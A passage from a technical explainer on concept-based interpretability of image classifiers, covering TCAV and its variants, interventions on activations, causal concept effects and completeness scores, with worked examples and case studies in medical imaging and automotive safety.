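4. Compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is based on their correlation, so accurate predictions bring it close to 1 and useless ones leave it near 0.

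Step 3 takes less work if the only question is whether the entry is active in a passage. The score is then the share of correct answers.

The score depends on which passages the test uses. Suppose an entry is active on the names of all seven days of the week but most active on "Monday". The top examples all contain "Monday", so the language model describes the entry as "the word Monday". If the test also draws its active passages from the top examples, the description scores 100%. If it draws them equally from all seven days, the description matches only one active passage in seven. With an equal number of inactive passages, none of which match the description, the score falls to 57%. As in the experiment with extreme images, testing only the clearest cases leaves out the other inputs that the concept covers.

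### The same test on an untrained network

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on untrained versions of Pythia with random weights, and had a language model name and score the entries in the same way. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for the trained networks.

One likely reason is that a random network still preserves much of the regularity already in its input text. It turns the word "cat" into an arbitrary vector, and although later layers mix in information from the surrounding words, the activations for "cat" stay similar across passages. A sparse autoencoder can therefore assign an entry to "cat", and the description "the word cat" will predict very well when that entry is active.

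A high score therefore shows that somebody can describe when an entry is active, not that training gave the network a concept. But the experiment doesn't prove that entries from trained networks are as trivial as those from a random network, because an entry for one word and an entry for sarcasm can get the same score, and an average over thousands of entries hides the difference. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with a random network and measuring how abstract the entries are. For example, an entry that responds to cats in several languages is much harder to explain by the form of the input.

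In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (2025), Paulo and Belrose skip the description and give a language model a version of the odd-one-out test, so a badly worded description can't cause a low score. But an entry for "cat" from a random network should also pass, since its examples clearly belong together.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) also use the entry's effect on the output, such as which words become more likely when they amplify it. They found that descriptions based only on inputs often miss this effect, and that combining both kinds of evidence works best. This approach seems better suited to revealing that a network is untrained, because amplifying its "cat" entry should make an arbitrary set of words more likely.

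## How is a concept's influence on a decision measured?

A network can represent stripes clearly in one of its layers without using them to classify an image as a zebra. Measuring influence therefore requires g, the part of the network after the chosen layer. An analyst can change the activations slightly along the concept vector v, change them by a larger amount, alter the concept in the image, or check how much of the output a set of concepts can reproduce.

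### Sensitivity

Let g(z) be the score of one class, such as "zebra", and let v have length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is its rate of change along v:

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [g(z + εv) − g(z)] / ε = ∇g(z)·v

The second form holds because a small step changes activation i by εv_i, which changes the score by about εv_i ∂g/∂z_i. The total change is about ε(v₁ ∂g/∂z₁ + v₂ ∂g/∂z₂ + …), and dividing by ε leaves the dot product of the gradient and v.

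The sensitivity can differ between inputs. Take a layer with two activations, the vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and the class score

g(z) = 2z₁ − 3·ReLU(z₂ − 1)

For images where z₂ is below 1, the gradient is (2, 0) and the sensitivity is 1.2, so the concept raises the score. For images where z₂ is above 1, the gradient is (2, −3) and the sensitivity is 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so the concept lowers the score.

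### The TCAV score and its test

To summarise a whole class, Kim and colleagues compute the sensitivity for every image of the class and count the positive values:

TCAV score = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

A score near 1 means a small step along v raises the class score for almost every image. A score of 0 is ambiguous because images with zero sensitivity count the same as images with negative sensitivity.

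Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two sets of random photographs, so a single score means little without a comparison. When both sets are random, the choice of which to treat as the concept is arbitrary. Swapping them reverses v and the sign of every sensitivity, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3. The average score over many random vectors is therefore 0.5, provided that no sensitivity is exactly zero.

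Kim and colleagues train the concept vector repeatedly, typically 500 times, with different random photographs as negatives. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, their baseline, by more than chance would explain. In one layer of GoogLeNet, some vectors for "dotted" had high scores for zebras but failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

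A small effect can pass the test. If 280 of 500 runs give a score of 1 and the other 220 give 0, the average is only 0.56, but the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007. All the runs also share the same concept photographs. If grass appears in most of them, every run may produce a vector that partly represents grass, and the test will detect a consistent effect.

Kim and colleagues also checked the score against an approximate ground truth, using the four networks they had trained on captioned pictures. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed that all four recognised cabs mainly from the image, and the image concept had high TCAV scores for cabs in each. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the image when the training captions were less reliable, and the image concept's score rose too. This supports using the score to compare concepts, but a score of 0.9 does not mean that a concept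 accounts for 90% of a network's decision.

### What counting signs leaves out

The count breaks down completely when g is linear. If g(z) = w·z + b, the gradient is w for every input, so

S(x) = w·v

for every image. All the sensitivities have the same sign, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. It is 1 even if w·v is 0.001. A random vector also scores 1 about half the time, which is another reason not to trust a single run. This situation is common, because the last layer of most classifiers is linear. In ResNet50 it arises even earlier, since after the last block of convolutional layers the network only averages over positions and applies a linear layer.

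When g is not linear, the score can still hide large differences in strength. Suppose that five images have the sensitivities

3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −4

Four of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The mean of all five is −0.7/5 = −0.14. A step along v therefore raises the class score for most images but lowers it on average. Both numbers are correct, but an analyst who sees only one of them will miss that two images account for nearly all of the effect. A plot of the individual sensitivities would show this.

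Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2019), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, proposed a score that takes the size of the sensitivities into account:

Br = R² × (mean of S / standard deviation of S)

R² measures how well the regression behind the concept vector fits the measured concept, so a poorly fitted vector gets a low score. For the five sensitivities above, the ratio is about −0.06, close to zero as it should be when there is no consistent effect. Dividing each score by the largest absolute value among the concepts then keeps all scores between −1 and 1.

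One test of Br used a ResNet101 that detects tumours in images of breast tissue. The texture feature "correlation", which describes how similar neighbouring pixels in the cell nuclei are, had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so both scores linked it to healthy tissue. The two scores differed for the Euler number, which describes the shape of the nuclei. The regression for it was so unstable that its vector may have been little better than random. Its TCAV score was still statistically significant (p = 0.01), while its Br was close to zero and not significant (p = 1.0).

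Br also depends on how much the sensitivities vary. Doubling every sensitivity doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so their ratio stays the same. A concept with a weak, uniform effect can therefore outrank one with a strong, variable effect. If all sensitivities are equal, as with a linear g, the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is undefined.

### Soft votes: α-TCAV

Another variant, α-TCAV, addresses the instability described earlier, in which tiny changes in v flip the signs of sensitivities close to zero. Schnoor and colleagues replace the vote, which is 1 if S(x) > 0 and 0 otherwise, with

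Φ(α·S(x))

and average this over the class. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. Nothing else in the score changes. As α grows, the votes become harder and the score approaches ordinary TCAV, while an α near zero gives every image a vote of about ½. For the five sensitivities, α = 10 gives a score of 0.70 and α = 1 gives 0.52.

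The result depends heavily on α, so Schnoor and colleagues derive two ways to choose it. Let τ be the standard deviation of an image's sensitivity when the analyst redraws the images used to train v. If α = 1/τ for each image, the image contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior preference for either sign. For example, an image with S = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 contributes Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

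The other choice, α = 1/(τ√(s − 1)), gives a single vector trained on all the images the same expected TCAV score as the usual practice of splitting the images into s batches, training a vector on each and averaging the scores. Under the same model, the variance of its score is no larger, so the analyst no longer has to choose between a stable vector and a stable score.

Under the first choice, α-TCAV measures confidence in the sign of an effect and gives little information about its size. More images make τ smaller, which pushes each vote closer to 0 or 1. With enough data, even a negligible positive sensitivity counts as a full vote, and a large one can't count for more. Measuring how much a concept matters still requires the mean sensitivity or a direct measurement of what happens when the concept changes.

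### Changing the activations

A derivative describes only very small steps. Let s be the strength of the stripes, and suppose that the zebra score is

1 − ReLU(1 − s)

The network's zebra score rises with the strength of the stripes, s, until s = 1 and then stays at 1. For a boldly striped zebra with s = 3, the sensitivity is zero, because slightly more or less stripe doesn't change the zebra score. But removing the stripes entirely would lower it from 1 to 0. If all the zebras in the test set have bold stripes, the TCAV score is 0, although the network depends entirely on stripes.

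An intervention reveals this dependence by making a larger change and running the rest of the network. In a concept bottleneck model, the user can simply overwrite the concept's value. In an ordinary network, the analyst changes the activations in one of three ways, where v again has length 1:

- Adding the concept: z′ = z + a·v, for a chosen step length a.
- Projecting it out: z′ = z − (v·z)v, which makes the reading v·z′ zero.
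- Setting it to a value t: z′ = z + (t − v·z)v, which makes the reading exactly t.

The effect is g(z′) − g(z). Researchers use the same operations to steer language models.

A reading of zero does not always mean that the concept is absent. If images without stripes have an average reading of 2, projecting the stripes out sets the reading to 0, which moves the activations far beyond "no stripes". Setting t to 2 would remove the stripes better. A reasonable step length for adding a concept is the difference between the average readings with and without it.

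The choice of vector matters here too, because the best direction for reading a concept may differ from the best one for changing it. An analyst can use a classifier's vector u for the reading and the mean difference d for the step:

z′ = z + [(t − u·z) / (u·d)]·d

The reading u·z′ is then t, but the activations move along d. In the earlier example of stripes and brightness, u = (1, −1) and d = (2, 0). Setting the reading to 1 for the image at (−0.5, 0.5) moves it to (1.5, 0.5), which adds stripes without changing the brightness.

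Projecting a concept out also removes only what v captures. If a network detects stripes through two separate signs and v captures only one, the class score may barely change because the network can still use the other. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the concept. A large effect shows that the output depends on v, but Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that a vector meant to capture horses may also capture the grass around them, in which case the grass accounts for part of the effect.

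### Activations the network never meets

An intervention can produce activations that no real input would cause. Take z = (3, 1) in a layer that ends with ReLU, and let v = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 2.6, and projecting the concept out gives

(3, 1) − 2.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, −1.08)

The layer can never output −1.08, since ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Later layers never received such a value during training, so the change in the output may mostly show how they react to unfamiliar activations and reveal little about how they use the concept. Activations that are each within the normal range can also form a combination that never occurs. Derivatives reduce this problem because they stay close to a real input, but v may still point in a direction in which no two real images differ.

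Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, limit how far each concept can move. Their method explains a wrong answer by looking for a change in concepts that would correct it. For a ResNet18, they trained vectors for 170 concepts and kept the 168 whose probes reached at least 70% accuracy. The method starts from a misclassified image and adds a weighted combination of concept vectors to its activations:

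z′ = z + w₁m₁v₁ + w₂m₂v₂ + …

Here m_i is the highest reading of concept i among the images used to train its vector. An optimiser adjusts the weights so that the network gives the right answer while as few concepts as possible change. The optimiser cannot add a concept that the probe already detects, remove one that the probe finds absent, or push a concept beyond the most extreme reading in its training images. For a zebra that the network had classified as an African hunting dog, the optimiser gave stripes a positive weight and polka dots a negative one.

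These limits rule out infinitely red images, but they apply to each concept separately. If two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of each raises both readings by 6, so both can end up beyond their limits. A combination of readings may also be unrealistic even when each one is normal. A successful correction shows that stronger stripes would have been enough to fix the answer, but not that faint stripes caused the mistake, because another set of changes might also have fixed it.

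An analyst can guard against these problems by comparing z′ with the activations of real images and by repeating the intervention with random vectors of the same length. If the random vectors change the class score just as much, the result is not evidence of an effect specific to the concept.

### Changing the concept in the image

The alternative is to change the input and let the network compute its own activations. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect this way:

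CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images. The notation do(C = 1) means making the concept present while leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting images that already contain the concept. If cars and bicycles often appear together, a network will give higher "bicycle" scores to images with cars, even if editing out the cars would not change those scores.

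Goyal and colleagues compared a concept's causal effect with its TCAV score, using pictures of a single coloured bar. The network had to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. In the training data, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red, but the network learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar. The causal effect of colour was therefore zero, but its TCAV score was 1.0. When both colours were equally common in each class, TCAV also showed no influence.

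The researchers suspect that the correlation between colour and class misled TCAV. A small model shows how. Let the first activation be 1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, and the second be 1 for green and −1 for red. Since 90% of green bars are vertical and 90% of red bars are horizontal, the first activation averages 0.8 for green bars and −0.8 for red ones. The mean difference between green and red is

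v = (1.6, 2)

If the score for "vertical" equals the first activation, every image has a positive sensitivity along v, and the TCAV score is 1. Recolouring a bar changes only the second activation, so it doesn't change the score for "vertical". Training the vector on equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars in each colour would give (0, 2) and a sensitivity of zero. The error comes from the original v, and interventions along it would repeat the error.

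Few edits to real photographs are as clean as recolouring a bar. Measuring how a doctor's gender affects a classifier would require pairs of photographs that differ only in the doctor's gender. Goyal and colleagues approximate such pairs with a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images with a chosen class and concept. They generate two images from the same internal code, one with the concept and one without it, and average the difference in the classifier's output across pairs.

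The generator learns from the same correlated data, so it may add cars whenever it draws bicycles. Goyal and colleagues say their method probably doesn't remove confounding completely, and they compared it with exact effects in settings where they could control the images. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails for concepts that exclude each other. The effect is also an average, so a concept that raises the output for half the images and lowers it equally for the rest has an effect of zero.

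### Completeness

The measures so far take one concept at a time. An analyst may also want to know whether a whole list of concepts accounts for the network's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score for this purpose. They measure how similar the activations for each part of an image are to each concept vector, and set low values to zero. A small trained network, the decoder, turns these concept values back into activations, and the original g computes the answer. The score compares the resulting accuracy with that of the unaltered network:

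completeness = (accuracy through the concepts − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing)

If the network is right 90% of the time, the version that receives only the concepts 74%, and guessing 10%, the score is (0.90 − 0.10) divided into (0.74 − 0.10), or 0.64/0.80 = 0.8. If the score is too low, *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests labelling more concepts that might be relevant.

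Completeness can detect concepts that sensitivity misses. Suppose the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present, and the network computes

g = c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂

where each concept is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sensitivity to c₁ is 1 − 2c₂, which is 1 when the second concept is absent and −1 when it is present. The TCAV score is 0.5 and the mean is 0, as for an irrelevant concept, although switching c₁ always changes the answer. With both concepts, the completeness score is 1. With only one, nobody can do better than guess, and the score is 0.

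Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They add the concepts in every possible order, record how much each one raises the completeness score, and average the results for each concept. In this example, whichever concept is added first raises the score by 0 and the second raises it by 1, so each gets ½.

However, a concept can predict the answer without influencing the network's decision. In the coloured-bar data, colour alone predicts the orientation correctly 90% of the time. If the network is always right and guessing is right 50% of the time, the completeness score of colour is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8, even though the network ignores colour.

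*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) provides a shortcut for such cases. For one yes-or-no concept c and a yes-or-no prediction, both written as 1 or −1, the best accuracy through the concept is

½ + ½ Σ |E[prediction | c]| · P(c)

where the sum covers both values of c. For the bars, the average prediction is 0.8 for green and −0.8 for red, so the accuracy is ½ + ½ · 0.8 = 0.9. This avoids training a decoder, which can take a long time, and it makes clear that the score measures association.

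Yeh and colleagues also measure both accuracies against the true labels. If the network and the concepts-only version are each right on 90% of the images but make their mistakes on different ones, the completeness score is still 1 even though they disagree on 20% of the images.

### From reconstruction to completeness

Kůr and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing the concepts with the network's own outputs. They consider discovery methods that have an encoder E, which turns activations into concept values, and a decoder D, which turns those values back into activations. The reconstruction is ẑ = D(E(z)). They define three errors, each a root-mean-square average over inputs:

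- Reconstruction error: the distance between z and ẑ.
- Fidelity error: the distance between g(z) and g(ẑ).
- Completeness error: the smallest error that any function of E(z) can achieve in predicting g(z).

Their main result is

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L · reconstruction error

The first inequality holds because decoding the concept values and applying g is one way to predict the output from them, and the best way can't be worse.

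The second requires a limit L on how fast g can change, so that for any two activation vectors

‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ L·‖z − z′‖

If we substitute ẑ for z′, the output error for each input is at most L times its reconstruction error. Squaring both sides, averaging over inputs and taking the square root gives the inequality. If g(z) = w·z + b, then L is the length of w. For example, if w has length 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the output error is at most 1.

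The true error can be much smaller than the bound. If w = (2, 0) and the reconstruction is off by (0, 0.5), the output doesn't change. Kůr and colleagues checked the bounds on ResNet50 with PCA, NMF, clustering, a sparse autoencoder and an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth after the last convolutional block. Most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output, and at the earlier layer some of them cancelled out when the network averaged over the image. The first inequality was tighter, since new prediction functions fitted to the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9% compared with the original g.

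When many layers follow the cut, multiplying their individual limits gives a valid L, but this L may be too large for the bound to be useful.

### When contributions add up

A small completeness error means that the concepts jointly determine the output, but not how much each one contributes. The contributions add up exactly if the decoder and g are both linear apart from constants. The output for the reconstructed activations is then

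g(ẑ) = b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …

where u_i is the value of concept i, and a_iu_i is its contribution. Kůr and colleagues show that three common rules all give this contribution: adding the concept to an input with no concepts, removing it from the full set, and multiplying its value by the gradient.

Take the earlier concept vectors for stripes, (2, 0, 1), and grass, (0, 3, 0), and let the class score be

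g(z) = z₁ − 0.5z₂ + z₃ + 0.2

The patch (2, 3, 1) contains one unit of each concept. Stripes contribute 2 + 1 = 3, and grass contributes −1.5. Adding the constant 0.2 gives 1.7, the patch's class score.

In this example the reconstruction is perfect. When it is imperfect, the contributions add up to g(ẑ), and the difference between g(ẑ) and the real output g(z) is the fidelity error. The rule also holds for class scores but generally not for class probabilities, because softmax, which converts scores into probabilities, is not linear.

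If g or the decoder is nonlinear, the three rules can disagree. Suppose the output is u₁u₂ and both concepts have the value 1. Adding either concept alone leaves the output at 0, so the first rule gives a total of 0. Removing either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the second rule gives a total of 2, as does the gradient rule. Kůr and colleagues bound the discrepancy using how fast the gradient changes and how large the concept values are. In their test with a nonlinear decoder, the bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, so it offers little practical guidance.

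Even exact results do not make the concepts meaningful, and Kůr and colleagues say that meaning needs a separate evaluation. Suppose an analyst replaces the amounts of stripes and grass, u₁ and u₂, with

p = u₁ + u₂
q = u₁ − u₂

The decoder can recover u₁ and u₂ from these, so the reconstruction is as good as before and all three errors are unchanged. The contributions also still add up. For the patch with stripes and grass, p is 2 and contributes 1.5, q is 0 and contributes nothing, and adding the constant gives 1.7 as before. But p does not represent a single property, so the explanation no longer shows that stripes raise the class score and grass lowers it.

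## What have concept embeddings revealed about image classifiers?

Doctors follow written criteria for many diagnoses, so analysts can compare those criteria with the concepts that influence a medical network. Other researchers have looked for expected concepts in networks designed for use in cars. Only some of these studies included a test that could have proved their findings wrong.

### Damage to the retina

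Diabetes can damage the retina. Doctors grade this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) by looking for particular signs in photographs of the eye. Kim and colleagues audited a network that predicts the grade, using concepts that included microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels, and scars from laser treatment. For grade 4, TCAV scores were high for the relevant signs and low for a concept with no diagnostic value.

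At level 1, a concept for aneurysms had a fairly high score, although doctors associate aneurysms with a higher level. The network also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor the researchers consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1.

However, the score does not explain the error. It shows that aneurysms tend to raise the network's score for level 1, which on its own would make a level 1 grade more likely. They could cause over-grading only if they raised the score for level 2 by more. If g₁ and g₂ are the two class scores, the relevant sensitivity is

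∇(g₂ − g₁)·v

Suppose a step along v raises g₁ at a rate of 0.5 and g₂ at a rate of 0.8. The difference is 0.3, so more aneurysms push the network towards level 2. If the rates were reversed, more aneurysms would push the network towards level 1, but the TCAV score for level 1 would be the same.

In *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, Storås and Sundgaard (2024) repeated the audit with public data and another network, DenseNet-121. For each of six signs, they used 45 images with the sign and 45 without it, and they balanced the other signs between the two groups so that each vector would represent only one sign. Microaneurysms ranked highest at level 1, as the diagnostic criteria suggest they should. New blood vessels ranked highest at level 4, the only level where they occur. The broad pattern held in this second network, but the odd result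 at level 1 did not recur.

Another exception occurred at level 2, where the highest-ranked concept was an abnormality of small vessels that doctors mainly associate with level 3. Storås and Sundgaard found that several level 2 images contained it, and that the network graded several level 3 eyes as level 2. This time the concept's high score is consistent with the error, because a sign that raises the network's level 2 score could lead it to grade level 3 eyes as level 2.

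Both studies compared scores with medical criteria. Neither reports altering the signs in a photograph to see whether the grade changed. Storås and Sundgaard also had no feedback from eye doctors.

They also trained a concept bottleneck model on the six signs. On the one dataset with labels for all six, it graded 55% of test images correctly, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. Correcting its wrong concept predictions on all test images raised the average accuracy across grades from 56% to 59%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, to 54%. This may be partly because severity depends on how much of each sign is present, while the labels record only whether it is there. Correcting only the misgraded images raised the average to 69%, but a doctor using the system would not know which images those were.

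### Tumour tissue

Graziani and colleagues audited a ResNet101 that classifies small patches of lymph-node tissue as tumour or non-tumour with 92% accuracy. They chose concepts from a grading system for breast cancer, in which pathologists assess the size, shape and texture of cell nuclei. They fitted regression vectors for these measurements using 300 patches from a separate dataset in which people had outlined the nuclei.

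A follow-up by Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, pooled the activations over positions before fitting the vectors. In the deepest layer tested, taking each channel's maximum raised the share of a measurement's variation that the regression explained from 43–50% to 60–70%. The follow-up reports these scores for the tumour class:

| Property of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br |
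|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Uniformity of texture | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Similarity of neighbouring pixels | 0.01 | −1 |

The texture results agree with the grading system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a warning sign. The result for area is less clear. Pathologists give larger nuclei a higher grade, but a step towards larger nuclei raised the tumour score for only about a third of the patches. The positive Br means the average effect was slightly positive. The network may use size less than pathologists do, or the effect of size may depend on other features of the patch.

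The two studies gave similar scores for contrast, which shows that the result is repeatable. But both used the same type of network and the same tissue datasets, so they don't show whether the result holds for images from other hospitals.

*CLEAR-HPV* tested its concepts on outside data. The method discovers concepts in microscope slides of head and neck tumours and uses them to predict whether a tumour is linked to the human papillomavirus. On slides from another source, where every tumour was negative for the virus, its two versions were 82% and 90% accurate, compared with 70% for the model they were built on. A model that always answered "negative" would have scored 100% on those slides. Better evidence that the concepts apply to outside data is that two of them, which correspond to tissue types pathologists recognise, had the same appearance in two outside collections.

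### Melanoma classifiers with known answers

Agreement with doctors' criteria is indirect evidence that an audit is correct, because nobody knows independently which signs the audited network uses. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training control classifiers to detect a single sign, such as an irregular network of pigment. A sound audit should identify that sign as the most important concept. To make the controls, they paired images that differed strongly in the target sign but little in six others.

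One study compared TCAV with an audit based on generated images. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures, generated images of skin lesions with seven adjustable signs from a dermatologists' checklist. The researchers raised the setting for one sign from 0 to 1, kept the starting noise and the other six settings fixed, and measured how the classifier's output changed.

The generated images identified the right sign for all 16 matched controls, while TCAV did so for 11. TCAV failed on all four controls that used the ViT design and on one ResNet-50. When the researchers retrained a classifier with a new seed, the rank correlation between the old and new concept scores averaged 0.32 for TCAV and 0.88 for the generated images. TCAV scores from a single trained network may therefore be a poor guide to its next version.

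The researchers then applied the image-based audit to real melanoma classifiers. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma output in all 15 classifiers trained on one public dataset and all six trained on another. In the first group, the average increase was 3.12 in log-odds, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 23. The effect of a second sign, regression structures, did not replicate in the second group. The pigmentation finding, which is better confirmed, came from generated images rather than a concept vector.

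When the pigmentation setting changed, however, the classifiers may have been responding partly to a blue-whitish veil. According to a separate concept model, the setting changed the reading for the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and the reading for pigmentation by only 3.2. Statistical significance alone was also weak evidence that the classifiers had learned their responses from real diagnoses, because classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses gave significant responses too. After the researchers adjusted for differences in output scale, the melanoma classifiers responded about four times as strongly as those trained on shuffled diagnoses.

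The audit had also failed its first validity test. The control for the blue-whitish veil differed more in two other signs than in the veil, because hardly any images had a high veil label. The researchers then designed the matched pairs. As a further check, they relabelled the images with a second concept model and trained new controls for three signs. The audit identified the right sign for all 12. But both concept models learned from the same expert-labelled images, so they may share some mistakes.

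### Pedestrians at different sizes

A car's object detector should represent a leg in the same way whether the pedestrian is near or far. *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) includes a check for this. To run such a check, an analyst can train one vector for "leg" on small figures and another on large ones, then test each on the other group. Two vectors trained on figures of the same size provide a baseline, since vectors from different images always differ somewhat.

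In a 2021 study, Schwalbe examined three networks, including the detector Mask R-CNN, and found that their representations of body parts were mostly independent of the person's size. Even if the concept vectors were identical for small and large people, the detector might still miss small people more often, because later layers could process them badly. Measuring how many pedestrians the detector misses at each size would test this directly.

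The thesis also uses concepts to monitor a detector while it runs. One rule is that eyes usually belong to an obstacle. If a probe finds eyes in a place where the detector reports no person or other obstacle, at least one of them is probably wrong. Fuzzy logic allows such a rule to be partly true. In one common version, the truth of "if a, then b" is

min(1, 1 − a + b)

If the probe gives eyes a value of 0.9 and the detector gives an obstacle 0.2, the rule has a truth value of 0.3, and the system can flag the image. Schwalbe reports that this check found a substantial number of errors. The check requires no labels for the new images, but a faulty probe can raise false alarms, and the system cannot flag a pedestrian that both the probe and the detector miss.

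### Rules for a face

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2020), in *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, turned concept predictions into logical rules. They trained three networks to tell normal faces from collages in which the eyes, nose and mouth were in the wrong places. All three were more than 99% accurate. The researchers then obtained the rules in three steps:

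1. Train concept vectors for eyes, nose and mouth, and use them to mark where each part is.
2. Record which parts are above or to the left of others, using the centre of each marked region.
3. Give these facts and the network's answers to a program that searches for rules covering the faces and excluding the scrambled ones.

All three rules require a nose, a mouth and a third part. They differ in the arrangement:

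| Network | Required arrangement | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.60% |
| AlexNet | Third part above nose and mouth, and left of nose | 99.05% |
| ResNeXt-50 | Nose above mouth, third part above nose | 99.75% |

The rules' outputs differed from the networks' on 8, 19 and 5 of the 1,998 test images respectively. The researchers chose 100 of these images for learning the rules and seem to have included them in the scoring, but 100 images are too few to account for the agreement.

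A more serious problem is that the networks classified nearly every image correctly. If a network and a rule are each right on 99% of images, they must agree on at least 98%, however the network reaches its answers. The VGG16 rule also works partly because of how the dataset was made. If the collages only swap parts among the four usual places, the normal face is the only arrangement in which the nose has a mouth below it and something above it.

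Researchers could test the VGG16 rule on a face with one eye on its chin. The rule would accept this face because the other eye is above the nose. If the network rejected it, the rule would be an incomplete description of the network. Rabold and colleagues describe their dataset as artificial and the experiment as a proof of concept. Still, an engineer can learn from such a rule which relations between the parts could account for the network's answers, which a heatmap cannot show.

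### Evidence for car safety

Schwalbe cites manual inspection from the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262, but this is hard to apply to a neural network because an inspector can read ordinary code but not millions of weights. A short list of rules is at least readable. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for a safety argument backed by evidence about the AI system.

Schwalbe's thesis proposes a template for such a safety argument. It distinguishes failures on ordinary new inputs, failures under small disturbances, and faults in the network's internal logic. Concept analysis mainly provides evidence about internal logic. Her summary reports no case in which a safety assessor accepted this evidence, and says the argument still has gaps that keep it from being convincing. For now, concept checks are a research proposal for safety assurance and cannot replace tests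 of the whole vehicle.

### Removing an artefact

If an audit shows that a network relies on something irrelevant, a concept vector can also help repair the network. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of skin images in which surgical ink markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores. The share of healthy cases that the network classified correctly fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

In 2022, Anders and colleagues described a way to find such artefacts by grouping similar heatmaps. If the heatmaps in a group all highlight a coloured plaster, for example, a person can then check whether the network relies on it. They then fitted a vector to the artefact and either projected it out of the activations or retrained the network with the artefact added to every class, so that it no longer helped to predict the answer. *Reveal to Revise*, a 2023 study by Pahde and colleagues, turned this into a repeated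 cycle of finding an artefact, correcting the network, and measuring its accuracy and remaining sensitivity to the artefact. They applied it to images of skin lesions and to X-rays used to estimate children's bone age.

A small example shows why the retest needs several sets of images. Let the first activation, m, be 1 if a lesion looks malignant and −1 if it looks benign, and suppose that its appearance matches the true diagnosis 80% of the time. The second, p, is 1 if the photograph contains a coloured patch and 0 otherwise. Half of the benign training images have a patch and no melanoma does. The network computes

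g = m − 2p

and diagnoses melanoma if g is above zero. Projecting out the patch direction, (0, 1), leaves g = m. With equal numbers of benign lesions and melanomas, the accuracies are:

| Test images | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Patches as in the training data | 85% | 80% |
| No patches | 80% | 80% |
| A patch on every image | 50% | 80% |

The repair lowers accuracy on images like the training data, because the patch helped the network classify those images. Someone who looked only at that row would wrongly reject the repair. The repair removed a danger shown in the last row, where the original network classified every melanoma with a patch as benign.

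The repair depends on the vector. If the analyst compares patched images with all unpatched ones, the patched group is entirely benign and the other group is mostly melanomas. The mean difference is then (−0.8, 1), which partly represents "looks benign". Projecting it out leaves approximately

g = −0.37m − 0.29p

This reverses the diagnosis, and accuracy falls to 20% on all three sets. Comparing patched benign images with unpatched benign images gives (0, 1) and avoids the problem.

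Dreyer and colleagues proposed retraining the network with a penalty, λ(∇g·v)², on its sensitivity to the artefact. In the example, the sensitivity along (0, 1) is −2, so the penalty is 4λ, and training can lower the penalty by giving the patch less weight. This is less certain to work in real networks. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of seven artefacts in skin images, which concluded that current methods do not remove this kind of bias.

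### Searching a whole model

Fitting a vector for every possible artefact would take too long. SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to cover all of a network's components at once. For each component, such as a filter, it collects the images that activate it most strongly and uses a vision-language model like CLIP to turn them into vectors, which together represent what the component responds to. A user can then search the network by typing "ruler" or "ink marking", without training a separate probe.

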